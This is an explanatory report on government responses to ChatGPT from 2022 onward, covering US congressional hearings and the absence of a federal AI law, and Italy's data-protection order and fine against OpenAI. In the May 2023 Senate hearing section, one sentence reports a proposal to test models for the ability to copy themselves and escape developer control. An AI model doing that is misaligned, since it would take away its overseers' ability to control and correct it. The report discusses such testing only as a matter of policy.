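# How fast governments responded to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

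## What ChatGPT changed and what governments had ready

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Governments responded in different ways and at different speeds. Four months after the release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In the United States, congressional committees held hearings and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110). Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union rewrote part of an AI law that its officials had drafted before ChatGPT existed, but the new duties for companies that make models like the one behind ChatGPT did not apply until August 2025.

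Comparing these delays requires choosing a start date and deciding what counts as a response. Neither choice is obvious, and both depend on what ChatGPT changed.

### What OpenAI released

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT as a free research preview and called it a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions. ChatGPT was built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. OpenAI took a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022 and tuned it for conversation. Human trainers first wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scored answers, and it adjusted the chatbot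 until its answers scored well. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT still had faults, including "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Test users had not known what to talk to it about, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), and the company spent a while on chatbots for specialists before releasing the general one almost as a last resort. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. OpenAI's own figure was a million within five days.

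The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December and about 100 million a month later, according to ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, and many others repeated the comparison. These counts are less certain than their wide repetition suggests. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) traced the first million to a single tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the 100 million to one web-analytics firm. ChatGPT's growth was also not a record, because the phone game Pokémon GO passed 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Korzekwa still calls the growth an outlier, and a more striking one because OpenAI had done no marketing.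 By the end of January 2023 (day 62), officials could find out what a language model could do by trying one in a browser.

### A leap in visibility

Specialists had seen most of this before, and civil servants could have read about it by the spring of 2021. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, noted that GPT-3 could do tasks it had not been explicitly trained for, after seeing a few examples or none. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a meeting of experts who thought it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. Several of them expected the trend to continue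 well beyond GPT-3.

GPT-3 was harder to try than to read about. *Romantic-Computing* (2022), a June 2022 paper on machine-written poetry, told readers to apply for an API key, a code that lets a programmer's software send requests to the model. Even OpenAI found it tricky to get GPT-3 to do what a user wanted, Kahn writes. ChatGPT removed both obstacles when it launched. In January 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, complained that the public and the media saw ChatGPT as a unique breakthrough far ahead of everyone else's work. "It's just not," he wrote, and Fortune (2023) reported that AI researchers broadly agreed.

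ChatGPT was mostly a leap in visibility rather than capability. A great many people found out at once what models could already do, though tuning for conversation did make the underlying model more useful.

The better candidate for a leap in capability is GPT-4, which OpenAI launched on 14 March 2023, day 104. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared it with GPT-3.5 on dozens of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0 to 86.4 percent. On a set of Python programming problems, it rose from 48.1 to 67.0 percent. On a simulated US bar exam, the result that made headlines, GPT-4 placed around the top 10 percent of test-takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 percent. Martinez disputed GPT-4's percentile in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. According to the summary in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), the reanalysis put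 GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. On those figures, GPT-4 still did much better than GPT-3.5 but did not outscore nine in ten lawyers.

Even GPT-4 looks less sudden when measured over a longer period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, with a suspected speed-up only from 2024. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted one basic measure of its performance (how well it would predict unseen text) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI admitted that certain abilities remained hard to foresee, but the people who build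 these systems could consult a curve that most officials did not know existed.

There are fairly strong signs that officials began paying serious attention to AI only after ChatGPT's release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had given tutorials on AI in Washington for years, usually to a few congressional aides. After ChatGPT, lawmakers filled the rooms. Deccan Herald reported this in December 2023 and wrote that the chatbot had also "blindsided" policymakers in Brussels. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the monthly average number of articles on AI in its sample of news sites rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it.

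*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as a focusing event, a policy studies term for a sudden event that draws public attention to a problem. That label fits, but the paper also calls the launch a carefully staged media event, which is hard to reconcile with a release so quiet that many OpenAI employees missed it.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of putting the same questions to elected county, city and township officials before and after ChatGPT's release, in spring 2022 (524 people) and spring 2023 (504 people). The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The survey left out state and federal officials.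 Its second wave also came after GPT-4's release, so the results can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of ChatGPT.

### What governments had in November 2022

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) points out that some governments had made AI regulation a priority long before ChatGPT. But officials had prepared for other kinds of AI.

The most ambitious text was the EU's draft AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021. Policymakers in Brussels had decided the year before to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology largely unregulated. The draft therefore put its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, school admissions and policing, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's global sales. Margrethe Vestager, who led the EU's digital policy, called the approach "future-proof".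 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, had sent 20 pages of comments on an early version, and told Deccan Herald that the list of high-risk uses left out ChatGPT and most AI systems. The draft was not yet binding, and it would have required a chatbot's provider to do little more than tell users that they were talking to a machine.

The EU already had a data protection law that applied to ChatGPT. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, had applied since May 2018. Its drafters had databases and advertising in mind, not chatbots, but OpenAI had trained its models on text that contained personal data, and ChatGPT collected more from its users. This gave national data protection authorities power over the company. They could demand information, impose fines and, most usefully here, order it to stop processing data immediately. They could not act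 on a chatbot's wider abilities, such as writing a student's essay, unless personal data was involved.

The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT launched. Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as a set of voluntary guidelines for algorithmic decisions that affect people's rights. Software that screens loan applications is one example of what it covers. Officials could quote its principles when discussing a general-purpose chatbot, but it gave them no power to act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that sets measurement standards, was still finishing its AI Risk Management Framework when ChatGPT launched and published it 57 days later, on 26 January 2023. Companies could use the framework to find and reduce the dangers in their own chatbots, but they were not required to.

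China was further along than many Western accounts suggest. Its regulators had adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, and in 2022 they issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound and video that software generates. *Timeline of AI policy*, a wiki chronology, lists the deep synthesis rules as taking effect on 10 January 2023, 41 days after ChatGPT's release. They required providers to label generated content and banned the spread of illegal information. Because these binding rules covered text, they applied to chatbots on the Chinese market, although regulators had been worrying mainly about deepfakes when they wrote them.

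Only the GDPR and the Chinese rules could force a company to do anything in the winter of 2022–23. Legislators and regulators had settled both in earlier debates about other technologies, which largely explains who could move fast.

### How to measure a delay

A capability surprise, as the term is used here, is the moment when an AI system shows abilities that most officials did not expect. The response lag is the time from that moment to a given government action, and it has three parts:

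*response lag = recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag*

The recognition lag runs from the surprise to the first official step aimed at it. The decision lag runs from that step to the adoption of a measure. The implementation lag runs from adoption to the day the measure binds someone or an institution does its work. Suppose a regulator opens an inquiry 60 days after the surprise, signs an order on day 150 and gives the company 30 days to comply. The three lags are 60, 90 and 30 days, and the response lag is their total, 180 days.

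The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so the earlier years of drafting do not count as a response to it. For the Act's rules on models like ChatGPT's, the recognition lag ends when EU negotiators first took up the new problem.

Other writers measure the delay differently. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) counts the days from a bill's proposal to its enactment. A flood-forecasting act that touches on AI took 664 days, and an act on AI training for federal procurement staff took 445. The paper compares such figures with the less than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This measure is close to a decision lag, but it leaves out the time before anyone writes a bill, which may be the more interesting part after a surprise. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with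 robots, separates observational, institutional and distributive lags. The observational lag resembles recognition, and the institutional lag roughly covers decision and implementation. The distributive lag concerns how long it takes to adjust who gains and who loses, an outcome that a count of government actions doesn't measure.

All of these draw on what scholars call the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual version, that the best systems improve markedly from month to month while major legislation takes years. That is true enough of major legislation, but governments have other tools, and Italy's regulator did not need a new law to act.

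The count also needs an end point, and a lot of confusion about who was "fast" in 2023 comes from mixing up four different ones. The easiest to reach is talk, such as hearings, summits and declarations. The second is promises, mainly voluntary commitments that companies make to a government in public and can break without legal penalty. The third is a binding measure, which is an order, rule or law that a company must obey. The fourth is a working institution, which is a body with the staff and access to do its job, such as an AI safety institute that tests advanced models. A government can hold hearings within weeks and still be years away from having a working institution.

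Executive Order 14110 shows how easily decision lag and implementation lag can be confused. Biden's signature on 30 October 2023 ended the decision lag, but not the implementation lag for every duty in the order. As TIME noted that December, many of its provisions told government departments to write guidance or reports, so its full effect would take time.

### Which day to start from

Moving the starting day changes the results a good deal, as two of the best-known responses show.

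| Start of the count | Italy's order (30 March 2023) | Executive Order 14110 (30 October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | about 34 months | about 41 months |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 120 days | 334 days |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 16 days | 230 days |

Counting from the release of GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT takes 104 days off both responses. That cuts Italy's shorter delay by 87 percent and Biden's longer one by 31 percent. The White House took almost three times as long as the Italian regulator when counted from ChatGPT, and fourteen times as long when counted from GPT-4.

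There is a decent argument for treating GPT-4 as the starting point instead. It was the bigger technical step, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that attention in Washington shifted in this period from the harms of AI in use to the risks of what the models themselves might be able to do. A model that does well on professional exams gives more reason for that worry than a conversational version of GPT-3.5 does. One could also argue for GPT-3, because the evidence was public from 2020 and governments ought to have read it. Dragoş Tudorache, a lead negotiator on the AI Act in the European Parliament, was already arguing before ChatGPT's release that the law must cover general-purpose models.

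The day numbers that follow nonetheless count from 30 November 2022 as day 0. Whether a capability is a surprise depends on what most officials expected, and ChatGPT changed their expectations, regardless of benchmark results. Italy's order named ChatGPT. Starting in March 2023 would leave out three and a half months in which perhaps 100 million people were already using the product. Starting in 2020 would measure how little attention officials paid to AI research rather than how fast they act once they are paying attention. Day 0 fits the executive order least well, because the order, issued 334 days later, was partly a response to a model that OpenAI had not yet released when the count began.

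## Hearings in the US Congress and the absence of a general AI law

Members of Congress were asking about ChatGPT within weeks of its release and held their first hearings on the new systems after 98 days. Four years later, Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety.

### How Congress noticed

Sam Altman spent the last week of January 2023 visiting lawmakers to explain what ChatGPT could and could not do. It had been out for 57 days, and Semafor, in *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023), found the timing unusual because new technologies have normally been around for years before Washington takes an interest. Altman also spoke that month at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), and previewed GPT-4 there weeks before the public heard about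 it.

By early June, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress. Sixty House members came to a dinner in May hosted by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became Speaker that October. At the dinner, Altman had ChatGPT draft a bill naming a post office after Lieu. Jack Clark, whose tutorials were now full, told Deccan Herald, "Everyone has sort of woken up en masse to this technology."

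The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI also rose, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University. So did the numbers of federal AI bills and of mentions of AI in the legislatures of 80 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). More organizations lobbied the federal government on AI, according to Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024).

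| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 18 | 131 | Stanford HAI |
| Federal AI bills proposed | 88 | 181 | Stanford HAI |
| Organizations lobbying on AI | 158 | 451 | Henshall |
| Mentions of AI in 80 legislatures | 1,247 | 2,175 | Stanford HAI |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold from 2022 to 2023 and the number of bills doubled, but only one of the 181 bills became law. Even the doubling of bills probably overstates ChatGPT's effect, because members tend to introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year Congress, and 2023 was a first year.

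Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted more than 3,400 people lobbying on AI in 2023, up 120 percent from the year before. It found that 80 percent of them came from industries outside tech, such as finance, healthcare and defense. OpenAI registered its first three lobbyists in the first half of that year, while Microsoft and Google had 169 between them.

### The first hearings

Two committees held hearings on AI on 8 March 2023 (day 98), six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists three witnesses for its hearing, none of whom worked for an AI company: the head of a digital rights group, a computer scientist from Brown University and the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

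The House hearing, "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?", followed that afternoon. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired it, read an opening statement on ethics and transparency, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. *Advances in AI* (2023), the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript, records Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, telling members that he had never seen anything happen so fast in 50 years of work. He wanted platforms to know where their content came from and who their users were, and to publish how their algorithms worked, but he put more weight on beating China. Merve Hickok, who chaired the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group, said the country was not ready. It lacked the laws it needed, she said, and the government lacked the expertise. According to CAIDP's summary of the hearing, Mace agreed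 with her in closing.

Congress's recognition lag ended with these hearings, 98 days after ChatGPT's release. Mace's House subcommittee could hardly have held its hearing sooner. Voters had elected a new Congress three weeks before the release, but it did not meet until 3 January (day 34), and committees then had to choose members and organize. The AI hearing was the subcommittee's first.

A better-known hearing took place on 16 May (day 167) before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, began by playing a recording that sounded like his own voice. He explained that software trained on his speeches had produced the sound and ChatGPT had written the words (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, said such a hearing could not have been held a year earlier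 because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

Three people testified: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes the AI industry. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of them which two or three rules they would adopt if they were king or queen for a day.

Altman asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape its developer's control, with independent experts auditing the results. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. He also wanted more money for safety research and an agency that could recall products. Montgomery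 wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to leave enforcement to existing regulators.

Altman and Montgomery disagreed about whether a law should regulate AI models or their uses. The EU's draft AI Act would regulate uses. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, objected to Montgomery that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator could not tell from a list of uses how to treat the tool. Hirono also doubted licensing, saying she couldn't picture a scheme that would cover anything so vast. Altman replied that the models of 2023 did not need licensing. He wanted it for much more powerful systems that might take a long time to arrive.

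Several senators still supported the idea of an agency that day, including Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license, and suggested that an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" would be easy to create. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, Altman said he loved his current job.

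By 25 July (day 237), the Judiciary Committee and its subcommittees had held five hearings on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that would have set up a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public warnings reached lawmakers that spring. One was an open letter dated 22 March (day 112) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Marcus signed the letter, and Fortune (2023) identified him as a signatory in its report on the May hearing. Blumenthal added a memorandum from the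 institute to the hearing record. The first hearings came two weeks before the letter, so it can't have started Congress's interest. It gave senators a witness and a specific demand, but they did not act on the demand.

The second warning came on 30 May (day 181), two weeks after Altman testified. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Lieu and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

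An exchange at the May hearing suggests why the signatories of the May statement thought they had to be so blunt that they would be hard to misread. Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman said that he feared the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear and that it was probably not unemployment.

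The influence of either document on what Congress did next is hard to trace. Among the 2023 bills that Stanford HAI's 2024 report highlights, the one closest to the statement's concern was introduced in July and would have told health officials to assess whether AI could help someone develop a harmful biological agent. Most of the others would have funded research, trained officials or ordered studies. Only one, on deceptive AI content in election campaigns, would have banned a use of AI outright.

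### Schumer's forums and the 2024 roadmap

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, thought that ordinary hearings, with a few minutes of questions for each member, would not produce a policy in time, so he held a series of closed meetings instead. The first took place on 13 September 2023 (day 287), and the guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Musk warned of "civilizational" risks, and Altman said that AI could help solve problems such as poverty. Deccan Herald reported that Schumer defended the guest list by saying the companies knew the technology best.

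Eight more forums followed before the end of the year. On 15 May 2024 (day 532), Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion in federal spending on AI and left the Senate's committees to write the laws. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, concludes that "there was little follow up."

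The forums led to a document, released eight months after the first one, that contained no bill. A former congressional staff member argued in Tech Policy Press that Congress already had dozens of bills relevant to generative AI, some from before 2023, but that lawmakers "started from scratch" anyway. By this account, privacy, competition and social media bills struggled for attention while senators attended the forums. The forums may have taught senators well, but they took up much of the period when interest was highest. Schumer's party lost the Senate in the November 2024 election, and every bill that had not passed lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025 (day 765).

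### Why hearings come quickly and laws do not

A committee chair can call a hearing by picking a date and inviting witnesses, and the committee does not have to agree on anything. To become law, a bill must in most cases get through at least one committee, and the House and Senate must then pass the same text. The Senate minority can usually block a bill that lacks 60 votes out of 100. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress.

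An AI bill has a longer route through Congress because no single committee is in charge of AI. Stanford HAI counted 13 House committees and six Senate committees that mentioned AI in their reports in 2023. At the May hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that the Commerce and Judiciary committees would have to decide between them how to proceed on privacy.

Procedure can't be the whole explanation, though. ABC News points out that Congress passed rescue measures for the banks in 2008 and for the whole economy in 2020 under the same rules. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told its reporters, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." ChatGPT surprised Congress but did not cause a disaster that both parties had to answer for.

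Many members blame a lack of knowledge. "We're not experts," said Lieu, though he has a degree in computer science. Kennedy asked the May witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) traces the gap to 1995, when House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan body that had advised Congress on technology since 1974. Members found other ways to learn. Kevin McCarthy, the Speaker in 2023, took colleagues to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023). Lack of knowledge explains a slow start better than it explains four years without a law, because members heard from 131 witnesses in 2023 alone and knew far more by 2026 than they had at the beginning.

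The lack of in-house advice left members of Congress dependent on the companies. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, said of OpenAI's Sam Altman, "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder." She said that licensing and testing rules could favor established companies such as his. Senator Josh Hawley also warned against praising OpenAI too soon. Members depended on the companies more in private than in public. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, industry supplied 27 percent of the witnesses at AI hearings, about the same as in the previous Congress. Its share rose to 37 percent only in the Congress that began in 2025.

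Some of the people involved think lobbying stopped Congress from passing an AI law. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lobbyists giving members slide shows and briefing papers, and reports that both lawmakers and lobbyists cite the absence of AI legislation as evidence that the campaign worked. But lobbyists have an incentive to claim credit, and a bill that never reaches a vote may have failed for other reasons. Altman also publicly asked for a stricter law than any Congress came close to passing. The companies' influence over the details seems better established than their power to prevent a law.

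Partisan division explains the absence of a general AI law better in the later years than in the earlier ones. In May 2023, Blumenthal called the effort "deeply and broadly bipartisan", and Graham was keener on a new agency than many Democrats. By September 2026, ABC News was reporting an open split. President Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", while Democrats pressed for strong action. Johnson, who had co-hosted Altman's dinner in 2023, was by then Speaker and largely deferred to the White House. If Congress had an easy moment to pass a general law, it was probably in 2023 or early 2024, before the parties took sides, but senators spent much of that time in forums and hearings.

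### The case for waiting

Some of the delay was deliberate. Durbin, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, told the May hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down" and avoid reacting to public sentiment, and that the founders had not designed it to keep up with innovation. Kennedy worried that members who did not understand AI might regulate it enthusiastically and do damage.

The senators' main example supports this caution more than they seemed to realize. Blumenthal, Durbin and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, all said that Congress had acted too late on social media and must not repeat the mistake. Several of them singled out Section 230, the provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. But Congress wrote Section 230 for a young industry in 1996, years before the large social networks existed, and later lawmakers spent years failing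 to change it. An early AI law could have become just as hard to correct.

A more recent cautionary example is Colorado, whose governor signed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. State lawmakers then tried to narrow it, could not agree how, and postponed the main compliance dates to mid-2026. Stanford HAI's 2026 report treats the law as a case study in how hard it is to put sweeping rules into practice. A federal law written in the summer of 2023 might also have relied heavily on Altman's advice, because so few other people were explaining the technology to members of Congress.

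Waiting makes sense if lawmakers use the time to prepare, but Congress prepared poorly. In September 2026, Moran was still calling on Congress to rebuild its technology office. A month later Baird (2026), a former senior adviser to the commerce secretary, judged in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress was unprepared. Members could also have taken smaller steps with little risk of locking in a mistake, such as funding a permanent technical staff of their own.

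### What Congress had passed by December 2026

The clearest AI statute since ChatGPT's release is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025 (day 901). It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated or altered images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Platforms had a year to set up their removal process, so that requirement took effect in May 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

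The act was hardly a response to ChatGPT, since it deals with images rather than language models and applies to real photographs as well as fake ones. But it shows that Congress could legislate on AI when the victims were easy to identify and neither party wanted to defend the conduct. The same kind of harm soon led the Senate to pass another bill, after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, generated sexual images of real people on a large scale. That bill was awaiting action in the House when Tech Policy Press (2026) reviewed the month of January.

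Congress came closer to restricting AI regulation than to passing a general AI law. In 2025 a major spending bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws, until the Senate removed it on 1 July (day 944). By then the states had become the main source of American AI law. They passed 49 AI-related laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, and 150 in 2025, according to the institute's 2026 report. In December 2025 the White House issued an order aimed at challenging some of these laws in court. In June 2026, Semafor reported that OpenAI was asking key states to pass matching laws, which would amount to a national framework without Congress.

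The discussion had shifted considerably by the time Altman next testified, on 8 May 2025 (day 890), almost two years after his first hearing. Senators wanted to know how the United States could stay ahead of China, Goldman (2025) reported. In July 2026, Altman told reporters in Washington that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*.

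Members of Congress drafted many AI bills. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, includes a section of active bills on the developers and deployers of AI systems. None of them had become a general AI safety law by early December 2026, more than four years after ChatGPT's release, even though Anthropic's Claude Mythos had alarmed officials that year.

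Stanford HAI's 2026 report counts 25 AI-related laws in the United States between 2016 and 2025, the most of any country in the G20 group of large economies, but says the country has no comprehensive federal AI legislation. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill for a national AI commission on 20 June 2023, 202 days after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, Baird proposed that Congress set up a bipartisan commission and give it six months to make a first report on what the government's role should be.

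## Regulators that used existing powers: Italy and China

The officials who first gave AI companies binding orders after ChatGPT's release used existing laws. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT 120 days after the release, and China had rules for public chatbots in force after 258 days. Relying on older laws let both act quickly, but limited them to the parts of the problem those laws covered.

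### Italy's emergency order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), had already used its emergency powers on Replika, a less famous chatbot that plays the part of a friend, mentor or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 (day 64), the Garante ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the data of Replika's Italian users. Press reports had described risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, according to JD Supra, and Replika did not check its users' ages. The Garante later confirmed those allegations and fined Luka €5 million.

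On 20 March, a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading about the fault in the press. It estimated in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) that the fault had affected at most 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users.

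On 30 March, ten days after the fault, the Garante's president issued an emergency order without waiting for the board to meet. The Garante's internal rules allow this in urgent cases, but such an order lapses unless the board approves it at its next meeting, within 30 days. The board approved this one on 8 April. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR gave the Garante the power to halt processing.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2023) gave four reasons for the order. OpenAI had not told users or the people whose data it had collected for training what it was doing with their data. It had no valid legal basis for using personal data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms restricted the service to people aged 13 and over, but nothing stopped younger children from using it. The Garante alleged breaches of five articles of the GDPR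 and gave OpenAI 20 days to reply.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. The Garante had told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT, but had not told it to take the website down. Blocking Italian visitors dealt with users' data, but not with the Italians' data that OpenAI had already used to train the model.

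Congress took an interest sooner, holding its first hearings on day 98, but Italy had a very short decision lag. The fault that prompted the Garante's inquiry occurred on day 110, so the authority took at most ten days from opening the inquiry to issuing a binding order. The first 110 days were recognition lag, which might have lasted longer if the fault had not made the news.

### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

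OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and the two sides held a video call two days later. OpenAI then asked the authority to lift the order. On 11 April (day 132) the board agreed to suspend it if OpenAI met a list of conditions, which the Garante published in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of the nine by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users
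- let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from third parties
- let people correct false information about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased
- show users the privacy notice before they signed up
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
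- give users an easy way to object to training on their conversations, if it chose legitimate interest
- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away those who were too young

The remaining conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante. It also had to submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May and start carrying it out by the end of September.

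On 28 April (day 149), OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven conditions. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service returned that day, four weeks after the block. The Garante welcomed "enhanced transparency and rights for European users", according to DW.

OpenAI's letter was less complete than that welcome suggests. The company said it was still researching how to correct false statements, and it offered people an email address and a form. New users had to enter a date of birth and existing users had to declare that they were over 13, so a child could still get access by lying about their age. OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for using personal data in training, so it did not have to ask for anyone's consent.

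OpenAI had more trouble with the later conditions. For the information campaign, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two national papers. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed on the content with it first, and in June it judged the plans for further publicity too small to reach the public. In September, OpenAI hired an outside company, Yoti, to check users' ages. One of Yoti's methods estimates age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

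### The fine and its annulment

The emergency order was only provisional, and the full case took much longer. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 (day 703), announcing the decision that December. The amount was about 1.6 percent of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023. It had three parts:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Poor transparency, no proven legal basis for training, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
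| Failure to run the information campaign properly | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 fault | €320,000 |

More than a third of the fine was for mishandling a publicity campaign, and about 2 percent was for the fault that had started the case. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

OpenAI argued that it was a small research organization that had not planned a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices quickly once ChatGPT grew. The quiet launch supports the first claim. The Garante rejected the defense, replying that a company must comply with data protection law before it starts processing personal data, and that OpenAI had been negligent in waiting to see whether the product succeeded.

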